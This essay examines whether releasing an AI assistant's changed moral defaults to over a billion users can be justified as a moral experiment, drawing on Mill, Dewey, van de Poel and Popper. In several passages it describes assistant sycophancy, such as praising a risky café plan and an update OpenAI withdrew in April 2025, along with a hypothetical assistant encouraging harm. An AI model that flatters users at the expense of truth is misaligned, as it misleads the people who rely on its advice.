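# Releasing one AI system's values to billions of people as a moral experiment

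## Moral experiments and how an AI system's values reach its users

Moral experimentalism is the view that moral principles are hypotheses, which people test by living with them and revise according to the results. It belongs mainly to pragmatism, the American school of philosophy that judges ideas by the consequences of acting on them. Its defenders usually have modest trials in mind, such as a person changing a habit or a school trying a new rule, and stopping if things go badly. Companies that run AI assistants now make similar changes on a much larger scale. A developer can change how its assistant handles a moral question, such as whether to flatter a user or give an unwelcome opinion, and hundreds of millions of people may be talking to the new version within days. Whether such a release is a moral experiment, and what could justify it, depends partly on what the philosophers meant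 by an experiment and partly on how an assistant comes to have values.

### Testing a moral view by living with it

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the idea its best-known phrase, "experiments in living", in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people are too fallible to know in advance which ways of life are good, so society should leave individuals free to try unusual lives as long as they do not injure others. Everyone else can then see how those lives turn out. He defended free speech in a similar way, arguing that a false opinion survives if nobody may contradict it. In Mill's experiments, the people who run the risk have chosen it, and many different lives go on side by side, so an observer can always compare them.

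Mill had less to say about how to interpret the results than the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey treated a value judgment as a kind of prediction that if you act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and you will value them. Experience can then support the judgment or count against it. Liking something is not such a judgment, since a child who shouts with joy at an ice cream is not predicting anything. An adult who gets a stomach ache from ice cream and wonders whether to switch to a lactose-free kind is making a judgment that she can check by eating some and seeing how she feels about it.

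Dewey thought that moral principles work the same way, and that they most need testing when circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* repeats an example from the textbook Dewey wrote with James Tufts. A citizen is loyal to his country and also believes that war is wrong. These convictions don't conflict for years, until his country goes to war and he has to choose between them. He can't work out from either principle which should give way. Dewey thought the great moral theories could help him see what is at stake but couldn't settle the case beforehand. On this view, he should treat his decision as provisional and be willing to revise it based on what he learns from acting on it.

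A more domestic case shows the steps. Suppose two parents have always punished lying, and they notice that their ten-year-old now lies more often and more skilfully. For Dewey, inquiry begins when a habit stops working, as this one has. The parents try to work out whether she is dishonest or frightened, and they imagine how possible responses would turn out, which Dewey regarded as a thought experiment. They decide that for one month, anything she owns up to by bedtime will go unpunished. After a few weeks of trying this, they appraise all the results, including ones they were not looking for. She confesses more, but she also breaks more things, and her older brother, who got no such amnesty at her age, thinks the rule is unjust. So they revise it, again provisionally. Confession still spares her a punishment, but she has to help mend the damage.

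This is a sensible way to learn mostly because it is small. The trial affects four people. If it goes wrong, the parents can return to the old rule that same evening, before anyone has grown used to the new one. They see their daughter every day, so they can notice bad effects quickly and stop them. They can also make a rough comparison with families down the street who still punish lying. The evidence is still poor, because the child may be confessing more because she is a month older, and we can learn little about other households from one. She also did not agree to the trial. But mistakes do little harm at this scale, and a thousand families making different mistakes can learn from one another, which is close to what Mill wanted.

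Critics of Dewey commonly object that we can learn from consequences only whether a means works, and that we need some fixed end before we can call any consequence good. Dewey replied that people find out what their ends are worth while pursuing them. In his example, a walker on the way to a lake comes to a deep ditch, and the only log long enough to bridge it is narrow. She remembers her bad balance and decides that she did not want to see the lake so much after all. The parents might similarly discover that they had wanted obedience less than they wanted their daughter to trust them. For Dewey, wanting something regardless of what getting it involves is not yet a rational preference. He conceded that some likings have to go unquestioned at any given moment, or deliberation would have nothing to start from, but they can be questioned later.

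The reply is a good one, but if acting on a judgment changes what people care about, a trial can change the standard by which they judge it. Dewey saw this and mostly welcomed it. His example is a man shopping for a suit who has always put durability first, but comes to care about style because he needs the suit for job interviews. That change is little cause for worry, but an adviser's influence can be more troubling. Someone who has spent six months with a flattering adviser may sincerely come to value flattery more, which makes it hard to say when a measured change is a moral improvement.

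Dewey also cared about who did the appraising. He held that inquirers need a community of fellow inquirers to confirm their findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also distrusted the idea that a wise few could discern the public interest, because their position tends to distort their view of it. In the household, the people who judge the trial live with its results. This is easy to overlook because it happens automatically in a small case.

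### How an assistant gets its default values

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that produces text piece by piece. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After this stage, the model can continue a sermon, a sales pitch or a threat, but it doesn't have a very settled manner. Most of its manner comes from post-training, in which developers use examples and reward signals to shape how the model talks and what it treats as important.

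When a user asks whether the poem he wrote for his wife's birthday is any good, the model's answer depends partly on its post-training. During post-training, people write sample answers to questions like this one, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces two answers to the same question, and a human rater or another AI model picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Its scores serve as the reward signal for further training, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the raters lean even slightly toward praise, the model may end up praising poems, business plans and bad decisions alike, even though nobody decided that it should. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the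 expense of truth or of the users' interests.

Developers also write down what they are aiming at. A model specification is a developer's published document about how its models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec; Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its own a constitution. Such documents cover matters like when to refuse a request, how to handle a contested political question, and what to do when honesty would hurt. They affect the model only through training. Staff can turn the text into instructions for raters, or have another model grade answers against it, or train the model on the document itself. Something can slip at each step, so a model may depart from its specification, and its behavior may change while the document stays exactly as it was. (There is a faster route too. A developer can place standing instructions ahead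 of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can edit them without retraining anything.)

The last step, getting the model to users, is the shortest. The model runs on the company's servers, and the app on a user's phone only sends messages there and displays the replies. To replace the model, the company directs those messages to a new one. Users don't install anything and may not notice the change. Developers who build on these models can often request a particular dated version, but app users mostly get the company's current default.

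### What counts as a value change

A value change is a change in how an AI system treats moral matters by default, such as when it flatters, refuses, warns or takes sides. For example, a man might tell his assistant that he will put his redundancy pay into a café on a street where two cafés have closed in the past year. One week the reply might include the closures and a question about how long his savings would last, and the next week, after an update, it might call his courage inspiring. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model over roughly this kind of behavior.

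Or suppose a nineteen-year-old asks whether she should stop speaking to her father because of his politics. One version of the assistant asks what has happened between them and sets out what she might gain and lose. The next version takes a side and advises her to cut him off. This change may hurt her father most, and he may never have used the assistant.

Neither change involves ability, meaning what the system can do at all. A model that gets better at working out the café's cash flow has gained an ability. One rough way to tell a change in ability from a change in default is to ask for the missing behavior. If the man says "list every reason this could fail" and the new version produces a competent list, the ability was already there and only the default has changed. Defaults matter because the people who most need such a list are unlikely to ask for it.

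A change in values is sometimes hard to distinguish from a change in ability. A refusal can look like an inability from outside, and a single round of post-training often changes both values and abilities. An increase in ability can also give existing values more influence. If a model becomes more persuasive, its advice to the nineteen-year-old will have more effect even though its leanings are the same as before. A value change doesn't have to be intentional, so an accidental shift toward flattery counts as much as one that a committee approved.

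### How many people one update reaches

OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT (wire story in CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). By late September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). The weekly figure was still above 1.2 billion in early December, and more than 100 million of those users were paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Google's Gemini app has also passed one billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

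Figures for the other large assistants are older or less direct. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, at one billion monthly users in May 2025, the last time Meta gave a total. xAI's Grok had 117 million monthly users as of March 2026. Anthropic publishes no count for Claude, but the research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 245 million monthly users in May.

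These numbers are not directly comparable. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, and companies may count generously. Google reported 900 million monthly Gemini users for May 2026, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. OpenAI described its September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include products other than ChatGPT. A difference of a few hundred million users matters little here. Even if each of 1.2 billion weekly users opened the app on only one day a week, spread evenly across the week, about 170 million people would encounter a new default in its first 24 hours. A change that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 12,000 people in the first week, and a trial in a household or a school would almost certainly have missed the problem.

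Dewey himself acted on both small and large scales. At the University of Chicago he founded an elementary school, known as the Lab School, to work out his ideas about education. He also publicly supported American entry into the First World War, and later became deeply disillusioned by it. He could revise his judgment, as his method required, but he could not undo the war. The philosopher Karl Popper later made limited, correctable steps an explicit condition of sound reform. In the household, the parents could stop the trial on any evening, they lived with its results, and the neighbors were unaffected. When a company changes the default for a billion people at about the same time, few comparable users may remain on the old version, and most of those on the new one don't know that anything is being tried. Can a method developed for small trials still teach people anything at that size, and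 can it still protect them when the hypothesis is wrong?

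## What makes a release an experiment, and what makes an experiment unbounded

Suppose a company retrains its assistant to suggest apologizing first more often when a user describes a quarrel at home. Nobody knows what this will do. Some couples may make up sooner, and some people may apologize to partners who hit them. The word "experiment" has three relevant senses, and a release like this can be an experiment in one sense but not the others.

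### Controlled trials, real-world trials and de facto experiments

In the strictest sense, an experiment is a controlled trial. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, reviews social scientists' definitions of an experiment and finds that they are nearly all about control. The researcher sets one thing before measuring another, assigns people to groups at random, and keeps everything else as alike as possible. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the thing she set is probably the cause. Mill wrote down the logic of this comparison in 1843, though what he called "experiments in living" had no such controls. The company would be running a controlled trial if it gave the apologizing version to one random group of users, left another random group on the old version, and compared how the two groups' quarrels went.

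A looser sense of "experiment" covers deliberate real-world trials that are run in order to learn but have no random assignment or comparison group. Kroes describes one variety, the "design experiment", in which the experimenters expect a messy setting and keep revising what they are testing. The parents who stopped punishing confessed lies for a month were doing roughly this. Kroes doubts that this counts as an experiment, because if you change the thing while you are testing it, you may no longer know what you have learned or which version it applies to. That seems too strict for the parents, who can learn that their household is happier under the revised rule without knowing which revision made the difference.

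In the loosest sense, a release is an experiment if its effects are unknown, whatever anyone intended. In such a de facto experiment, the company may simply think that the apologizing version is better and switch everybody to it.

### Technology as a social experiment

The idea of a de facto experiment is older than chatbots. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), and proposed informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. In 1994, Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued similarly in "Society as a laboratory", mainly on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict the risks of a new technology. A European expert group warned in 2007 that citizens might routinely be taking part in experiments "which are not called by name".

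Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, recounts this history and defines a technology as experimental if people have too little operational experience with it to judge its social benefits and risks straightforwardly. By this definition, Google Glass, a pair of camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging whether the waste can be stored safely for up to 10,000 years.

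Van de Poel's nuclear example fits AI assistants well. Companies have years of experience with chatbots, and they can find out within hours whether a new version crashes or puts people off. They have much less experience with how a particular moral default affects people over several years. So releasing the apologizing version might be ordinary as software and still be experimental in its effects on marriages.

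Van de Poel's reason for calling such a release an experiment, and not just a risk, comes from a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that changing it is very hard. Van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adapting it, because he thinks the better predictions many ethicists seek will always miss things. This turns a de facto experiment into a deliberate one, which he would judge against sixteen conditions adapted from the ethics of medical research.

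### Is the framing irrelevant, or too loose?

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that framing new technologies as social experiments is irrelevant to their ethics. The framing replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with whether it is an acceptable social experiment. According to Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, which summarizes a chapter of Peterson's textbook, this appeals to people because the new question might be easier to answer. Peterson's counterexample was that whether President Truman was experimenting hardly seems to matter to whether he should have used the atomic bomb. Van de Poel defended the framing in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), and Peterson answered with *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), criticizing three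 possible motivations for it.

Peterson is right that the new question can't replace the old one. A company might run a careful experiment that it should never have begun, or rush out an untested change that was plainly right because the old version was telling people how to hurt themselves. But when nobody knows a release's effects, nobody can fully answer the old question yet, and treating the release as an experiment is useful because it leads people to ask who is watching and who can stop it. The word "experiment" also matters because moral experimentalism offers a justification that applies only to experiments, so a company that wants to use it has to show that it is running one.

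Other critics complain that the word "experiment" is now used so broadly that it means very little. In *Policy experimentation*, Huitema, Jordan and colleagues (2018) note that some writers apply it to anything out of the ordinary. They adapt an old warning: "if everything is an experiment, then maybe nothing is". The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* uses the word broadly, counting many technological products as human experiments "to some degree". It then argues, reasonably, that if medical trials need strict ethical controls, products that affect people at least as much should have them too. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sees experimenting as a distinctive combination of acting and observing. In a remark quoted by Mollen (2025) in *Prototype Ethics*, he complains that some academics use "experiment" for activities that stand out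 for their lack of planning and monitoring.

Van de Poel can answer part of this, because his definition excludes some things, such as the bridge of known design. Hansson's point is harder to dismiss. People respect a controlled trial because somebody planned it and watched the results, while critics call something a de facto experiment partly because nobody did. The two senses are close to opposites, and a company that says "we are experimenting" can gain the respect given to controlled trials while running only a de facto experiment. A typical release probably falls in between. The company acts deliberately and observes some things closely, such as how often people come back. If it never looks at what happens in users' homes, it has tested whether people like the apologizing version, but that version's effect on their marriages remains a de facto experiment.

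Kroes has a different objection. An ordinary experimenter is separate from what she studies and can intervene in it or stop the experiment. He argues that nobody is in that position with a power grid or a transport system, because the operators are part of the system and may go on strike or break a protocol they think is wrong. This applies only partly to AI assistants. A developer controls its model much more tightly than anyone controls a power grid, since it can replace the model for every user. But it doesn't control the people who act on the model's advice, and its own staff may be using the same advice in their own lives.

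### Why Mollen studies deliberate trials instead

The philosopher Joost Mollen avoids the dispute by choosing a different subject. In *Prototype Ethics* he calls technology-as-experiment and real-world research "distinct phenomena". The first is a way of evaluating any new technology by asking whether introducing it would be ethical if we thought of it as an experiment. Mollen wants to study the second, which consists of activities that people undertake under real-world conditions explicitly to learn something. This category is broader than trials without controls, because it includes randomized tests on websites as well as self-driving cars on public roads. It excludes a company that changes a default for everyone and has no interest in learning the effects.

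With the category narrowed like this, Mollen (2025) can make a strong case in *LLMs beyond the lab* that AI developers need such research, because the alternatives, benchmarks and forecasts, are limited. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, may cover only the abilities its designers thought of, and a good score in the laboratory may not carry over to a school or an office. Some benchmarks that are supposed to measure fairness or safety don't clearly define those terms. Forecasts are difficult because the places where people use these systems are too complicated to predict with much confidence. Mollen thinks both problems are worse for language models, whose inner workings are hard to inspect and which may behave in ways that smaller versions did not.

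His argument applies especially to value changes. A benchmark can count how often the assistant suggests an apology, but someone has to look at what real people do to learn whether the apology was any good, or whether the other person should have apologized instead.

Mollen also reports van de Poel's view that a small, closely watched trial makes harms fewer and easier to put right, but he doubts that AI developers can easily use what they learn from one. He thinks a language model can't be repaired as simply as a manufacturer can redesign a toaster after an accident, and that monitoring might at best lead to a recall. This is too pessimistic about developers, who can retrain a model or edit its standing instructions, although they can't be sure that the repair won't change other behavior. His view is more accurate for a school or hospital that only pays for access to the model.

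Acting deliberately adds responsibility as well as knowledge. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, separates observational research, which records what would have happened anyway, from experimental research, in which the researcher causes what she studies. Reading old conversations about quarrels is observational, while changing the advice is experimental. Experimental research carries more moral weight because the researcher helps to produce what she measures. None of this is an argument for universal release, meaning giving a changed model to all users at about the same time, because developers who need to see how real people respond can often learn this from a limited number of them.

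### Five limits

A bounded experiment limits who is exposed to the change, how long the trial lasts, and how far the effects spread beyond the people in the trial. The trial ends unless somebody decides to continue it. There is also a way to undo the effects, and a control group that does not receive the change serves as the comparison. An experiment is unbounded to the extent that it lacks these five features.

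Several of van de Poel's conditions are similar, such as containing risks and scaling up gradually. He does not ask for a control group, because he has trial-and-error learning in mind. But a gradual change in how people treat each other is easy to miss or blame on something else when there is nobody to compare them with.

The table applies the five limits to four cases, with 1.2 billion weekly users as the whole population. In the A/B test, which is assumed to run for two weeks, a company randomly gives users one of two versions and measures how they respond. In a staged release, the company gives the change to successively larger groups and can stop between steps.

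| Case | Who meets it | How long | How far effects spread | Undoing it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bridge of known design | Anyone who crosses | Decades | Mostly the local area | Easy to close, costly to remove | Many similar bridges |
| One-percent A/B test | About 12 million users | Two weeks | Users' families and friends | Old version is still running | The other 99 percent |
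| Staged release | More people at each step | No end after the last step | Wider at each step | Easier at the early steps | Gone after the last step |
| Universal release | All 1.2 billion users | No end | No limit | Old model can return, but users have already acted | Only weak ones |

A bridge of a familiar design has no end date and would be expensive to remove, yet few people would worry about it, because engineers already know how such bridges behave. This knowledge makes it barely an experiment in van de Poel's sense. Missing limits matter when people also don't know what the effects will be, so "unbounded" is a criticism only of something experimental.

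The A/B test does well, but its one percent is twelve million people, more than the population of Belgium. It also affects people who never use the assistant, such as the husband who gets the apology. This spread of a treatment's effects to people who did not receive it is called interference, and it makes a simple comparison unreliable. If the company assigns each account at random, only about one in 10,000 couples in which both partners use the assistant will have both on the new version. The company would therefore learn very little from the test about quarrels in which both partners get the new version's advice, but a universal release would put all these couples on that version.

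Being bounded doesn't make a trial permissible either. The twelve million people in it may not know they are. Mollen's dissertation calls it "coupling" when people can no longer choose one thing without another. For two years, researchers in Eindhoven tested lighting meant to reduce aggression on a popular nightlife street, and anyone who wanted a night out there had to take part in the test. An A/B test couples using the assistant with being a subject for one user in a hundred, and a universal release does so for every user.

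A staged release is a bounded experiment until its last step, when it becomes unbounded unless the company keeps some users on the old version. Its value depends on what the company looks for at each step and for how long. If each step lasts two days, the company will catch crashes and angry complaints but miss slow changes, such as a change in who apologizes to whom.

Universal release lacks the limits on people, time and spread. It can be partly undone, because the company can roll users back to an earlier version of the model. But as Kroes points out, stopping an experiment doesn't always restore what was there before. His example is a beam that engineers load until it buckles. The company can also make some comparisons. It can compare users with themselves a month earlier, although other things will have changed, or with people who use a rival assistant, although those people chose it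 for their own reasons.

### The central argument

These definitions make it possible to state an argument against justifying universal release as a moral experiment.

1. Moral experiments are justified only if they are small, local and reversible.
2. Releasing one model's values to vast populations is a moral experiment.
3. Such a release is not small, local or reversible.
4. So moral experimentalism does not justify it.

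The conclusion leaves open whether the release is justified in some other way, for instance because users agreed to it or because the old version was dangerous. The third premise claims more than the argument needs. The first premise requires all three features, so the argument holds if the release lacks any one of them. A company that proves its release perfectly reversible still has to explain how it is small.

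A company could deny premise 2 by saying that it was improving a product and had no moral hypothesis to test. This may be true in the stricter senses of "experiment", but the company still wouldn't escape the conclusion, because moral experimentalism's justification for experiments doesn't cover a release that isn't one. The denial would only give the company a reason to say that the ethical rules for experiments don't apply to it. In the de facto sense, premise 2 is hard to deny for any value change whose effects are largely unknown, including an unintended one.

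"Experiment" must keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If premise 2 is about de facto experiments, premise 1 must be too, and it becomes very demanding. It would imply that launching the smartphone worldwide was wrong, and quite possibly that introducing the printing press was too. A defender of the argument does better to read "experiment" as something people do in order to learn, and to accept that premise 2 then holds only for some releases, because the others aren't moral experiments.

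Premise 3 can be disputed on the facts. A company can restore an old model quickly, and it can release a new one in stages. Most users may ignore advice to apologize, and then the effect on each person would be slight, however many people there are. Whether these objections succeed depends on how companies release models and on what users have done before the company restores the old version.

Premise 1 is perhaps the easiest of the three to doubt. Some effects appear only at scale, as with the couples who both get the same advice, so a rule that allows only small trials may prevent people from learning about the effects that matter most. It is also unclear which choice is the cautious one. The old version had moral defaults too, a billion people were already living with them, and probably nobody had tested those either. If keeping the old default is as much an experiment as changing it,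 premise 1 rules out both and leaves the company no permissible option. A defender of the premise has to explain why a small step away from present arrangements is safer than a large one, even when nobody has tested those arrangements. Karl Popper tried to do this for political reform.

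## Piecemeal and holistic social engineering

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) attacked plans to remake a whole society according to a blueprint, which he called holistic or Utopian social engineering. He recommended piecemeal social engineering instead, meaning limited, cautious reforms whose results people can check and correct. Popper thought a small step away from existing institutions was safer because people could see what difference it had made. His preference doesn't depend on those institutions being good or having been tested.

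### Why people can't learn from sweeping change

Popper's argument, spread over both books, comes to something like this:

1. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a social reform, so every reform will involve mistakes.
2. People can improve a reform only by learning from its mistakes.
3. They can learn from a mistake only if they can tell which step caused it and can hear from the people it hurt.
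4. Sweeping change mixes up causes and gives planners a reason to silence complaints.
5. So people should reform society by steps that they can trace and correct.

The first premise depends partly on what Popper called the "human factor". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that even a carefully designed institution will behave somewhat unpredictably because people staff it, and that planners cannot have the knowledge they need because they have too little experience of planning on such a scale. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, points out that planners could gain experience by trying. He still thinks Popper was right, because Soviet planners did try. If their plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died there, funeral directors had to produce the other 200 anyway.

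Popper's piecemeal engineer compares the results he expected with the results he got, and avoids reforms so complex that he can't "disentangle causes and effects" (quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*). Suppose a town moves the start of the school day to ten o'clock, gives every pupil a laptop and replaces half the teachers, all in the same September. If exam results fall, the council won't know which change to undo. If it had only moved the start time, it could still be wrong about the cause (there might have been a bad flu season), but it would have fewer possible causes to consider.

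Rebuilding a society takes a long time and inconveniences many people. Planners can't stop for every objection, so they learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was failing. Popper thought they would eventually try to change people to suit the plan. The plan could then hardly fail, because the planners would have altered the people whose reactions were supposed to test it.

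Popper overstated the link between sweeping change and censorship. Clement Attlee's government remade British health care and nationalized major industries after 1945 while its opponents were free to attack it, and voters removed it in 1951. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on his essay, Popper himself accepted that a democracy defending itself against aggression could take broad measures without suppressing criticism. His point about changing people is more worrying in the case of AI assistants, because changing people doesn't require a censor. An assistant that flatters by default could do it just by giving users a taste for flattery.

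### Whether Popper cared about size or caution

A reform such as a new tax can affect everyone in a country at once and still be piecemeal in Popper's sense. In *The Open Society*, his examples of piecemeal experiments include new kinds of insurance and taxation, which he writes have "repercussions through the whole of society without remodelling society as a whole". Popper often describes piecemeal reform in terms of size, writing about "small adjustments" and saying that reform should be "small scale". But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes "small scale" to mean changing one institution at a time, which puts no limit on how many people the institution serves.

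Popper is more explicit in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he says that even constitutional reform can be piecemeal and that a series of small reforms might eventually change a society's class structure. He declines to draw a precise line between piecemeal and holistic engineering, and concludes that in practice they differ "not so much in scale and scope as in caution" and in readiness for surprises. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform can go, while the holist has already decided that society needs complete reconstruction and so gives little weight to evidence that it won't work.

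Popper therefore doesn't support the central argument's first premise, that moral experiments are justified only if they are small, local and reversible. His text gives no reason to insist on "local". Smallness matters to him because it keeps causes traceable and limits the damage from mistakes, and people can correct a reform without being able to undo it completely. He could accept a weaker premise, that an experiment is justified only if the people running it can trace its effects, hear about the harm and correct it before it becomes very great. The third premise would then have to be that releasing one model's values to a vast population fails this test, which will be true of only some releases.

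Caution is a weak standard, though, because anybody can claim to be cautious. Popper himself misapplied his own distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that while writing these books, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He later became an unambiguous opponent of Soviet communism. If Popper could make this mistake, a company's assurance that it is being careful shouldn't count for much. Outsiders need signs they can check, such as whether the company said in advance what it expected to happen and whether anyone looked afterwards at what did happen.

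Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, finds a different weakness in the distinction. Popper strictly separated facts from decisions. In his view, an engineer can discover whether a measure achieves an aim, but no experiment can show that the aim is right, so citizens have to choose it. Cornelissen argues that Popper needs an account of how people can choose aims rationally, but that his theory of knowledge doesn't allow for one. Dewey avoided this problem because he thought experience could correct aims as well as means.

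This disagreement matters more for a value change than for a new tax. Suppose a company makes its assistant less willing to tell a nineteen-year-old to cut off her father. Researchers using Popper's method could measure how many of these daughters still speak to their fathers a year later, but not how many should. His argument about learning from mistakes can therefore help them judge when a moral experiment will be informative, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

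### The amount of change and the number of people

A reform can be large because it changes a lot or because it reaches many people. The table separates these two kinds of size, with a small and a large example of each.

| | Reaches few people | Reaches very many people |
|---|---|---|
| Alters little | A regional pilot, in which an assistant suggests apologizing first, but only in New Zealand | A one-line amendment to an assistant's instructions, released to all users |
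| Alters a lot | A new constitution for one town | OpenAI's October 2026 reorganization of its Model Spec, if training follows it closely |

Popper said that people find it very hard to learn from very big mistakes, for technical and moral reasons. The technical reason, as Knowt summarizes it, is that nobody can attribute the results to particular measures. The moral reason is that people find it hard to criticize actions that involve many lives. The technical problem gets worse as a reform makes more changes, and the moral problem gets worse as it reaches more people. A one-line amendment can avoid the technical problem and still have the moral one, because the staff who released it might have to admit they had harmed a very large number of people.

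The town's constitution has the opposite problem. Suppose 8,000 residents replace their elected council with an assembly drawn by lot and rewrite their tax rules at the same time. They may never know which change caused which effect. But the neighboring towns still have councils, so everyone can learn something about whether the package worked by comparing the towns, and any harm would mostly stay in the one that tried it.

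The New Zealand pilot changes one thing and leaves the rest of the world unchanged for comparison. But New Zealanders may quarrel and make up differently from people elsewhere, so a good result there might not hold in Nigeria or Japan.

A one-line amendment may also affect many institutions at once, because an assistant works inside all of them. A line such as "Do not raise risks that the user has not asked about" would affect both a nurse checking a dose and a couple about to sign a mortgage. This makes Popper's rule of changing one institution at a time almost impossible to follow. The company knows what it changed, but the effects will be scattered among hospitals and homes that it doesn't observe.

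OpenAI's reorganization of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 is the largest of the four in both respects. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company arranged its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. It was also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

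If users later complained that ChatGPT had become preachy, OpenAI might struggle to tell whether the cause was the new values, the missing style rules or a new training method. Popper also advised reformers to fight definite evils, because people can agree about those and see whether they are shrinking. Harm minimization fits this advice fairly well, but it is much harder to say what result would show that the guidance about care was mistaken.

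Still, the revision isn't a Utopian blueprint. It is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and it treats people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value, within limits that OpenAI sets. The company can train models on either version and compare them before releasing anything. Popper's category of piecemeal constitutional reform seems about right, provided that OpenAI makes such comparisons and acts on them.

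However, the revision brings OpenAI closer to a role it had said it didn't want. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained why models should follow a chain of command rather than decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Having models decide that way would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October version doesn't ask models to choose which instructions to obey either. But when the instructions don't cover a case, the model has to use judgment, and during training somebody at the company has to decide which judgments were good.

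### What is lost when one model serves everyone

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom came to a view like Popper's by thinking about how officials work. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that administrators can't rank all their values and then compare every possible policy. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, and try again if it disappoints. This approach, known as incrementalism, partly avoids the problem about aims, because people can agree on a step without agreeing on why it is right. A priest and a secular therapist may disagree about what marriage is for but still agree that an assistant shouldn't take a husband's side after hearing only his account of a quarrel.

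Each of Lindblom's officials considers only a little, and he relied on rival agencies and interest groups to watch for whatever that official neglects. A company that adjusts its assistant's defaults by itself also takes small steps, but without most of that outside scrutiny.

In "A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism" (1998), the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed that local bodies be free to solve problems in their own ways, provided they share what they learn. Central bodies would compare the results and raise the standards for everybody as better methods appeared. In later work they applied this to American drug treatment courts, where judges supervise offenders' treatment. If one court keeps most of its participants in treatment and another loses half of them in a month, the second can find out what the first is doing.

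Democratic experimentalism needs local variety and pooled results. A company with a single model can pool results easily because every conversation passes through its servers, but it has much less variety to learn from. If the model suggests apologizing first in every country, the company can't easily discover that this works well in one place and humiliates people in another. A single model also leads everyone to make the same mistakes. If a thousand families get the same bad advice about lying, they may not notice that it is bad.

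OpenAI could reply that its model doesn't treat everyone the same. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, most of the spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override within limits the company sets. A school can make its assistant strict, and a user can ask for blunt criticism. Rival companies' assistants also provide some variety. But many people will never change a setting, and those who do choose for themselves, so comparing them with everyone else wouldn't reliably show what the settings did. The school also doesn't have to report what happened. A company that took Dorf and Sabel seriously might run different defaults in different regions for a year and publish how they compared.

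### The status quo and the reforms that need everyone

Critics on the left have long thought that Popper's method protects existing power. Generation Online's unsigned polemic *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack* calls him a conservative with a technocratic view of politics, in which engineers build and adjust institutions. It objects that he never considers whether a demand for total change might come from people's collective experience and shared interests rather than a theorist's blueprint.

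The charge of conservatism is partly unfair, since Popper thought that piecemeal reform could change the class structure. Lindblom argued similarly in 1979 that a quick succession of small changes can transform a society sooner than an occasional large one. An AI company that revises its assistant every few weeks could change the assistant's values a great deal in a year. But if each change looks harmless when staff compare it with the previous version, the assistant could end up with values that nobody would have approved at the start. Someone should also compare the current version with the one from a year or two ago.

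The political scientist Yehezkel Dror made a better version of the objection in 1964. He argued that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. If an assistant is encouraging suicidal users to hurt themselves, its present policy is not satisfactory, and the company shouldn't spend months on gentle adjustments. Popper would probably agree, since he wanted reformers to deal with the most urgent evils first. Dror's condition about stable means is harder to meet, because models are changing so quickly that lessons about one model's defaults may not apply to its successor.

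Other critics point out that some reforms work only as a whole. On September 3, 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, a change it could not sensibly have tried on one percent of drivers. But the reform altered essentially one rule, after about four years of preparation, so it was piecemeal in Popper's sense even though it was nationwide rather than local.

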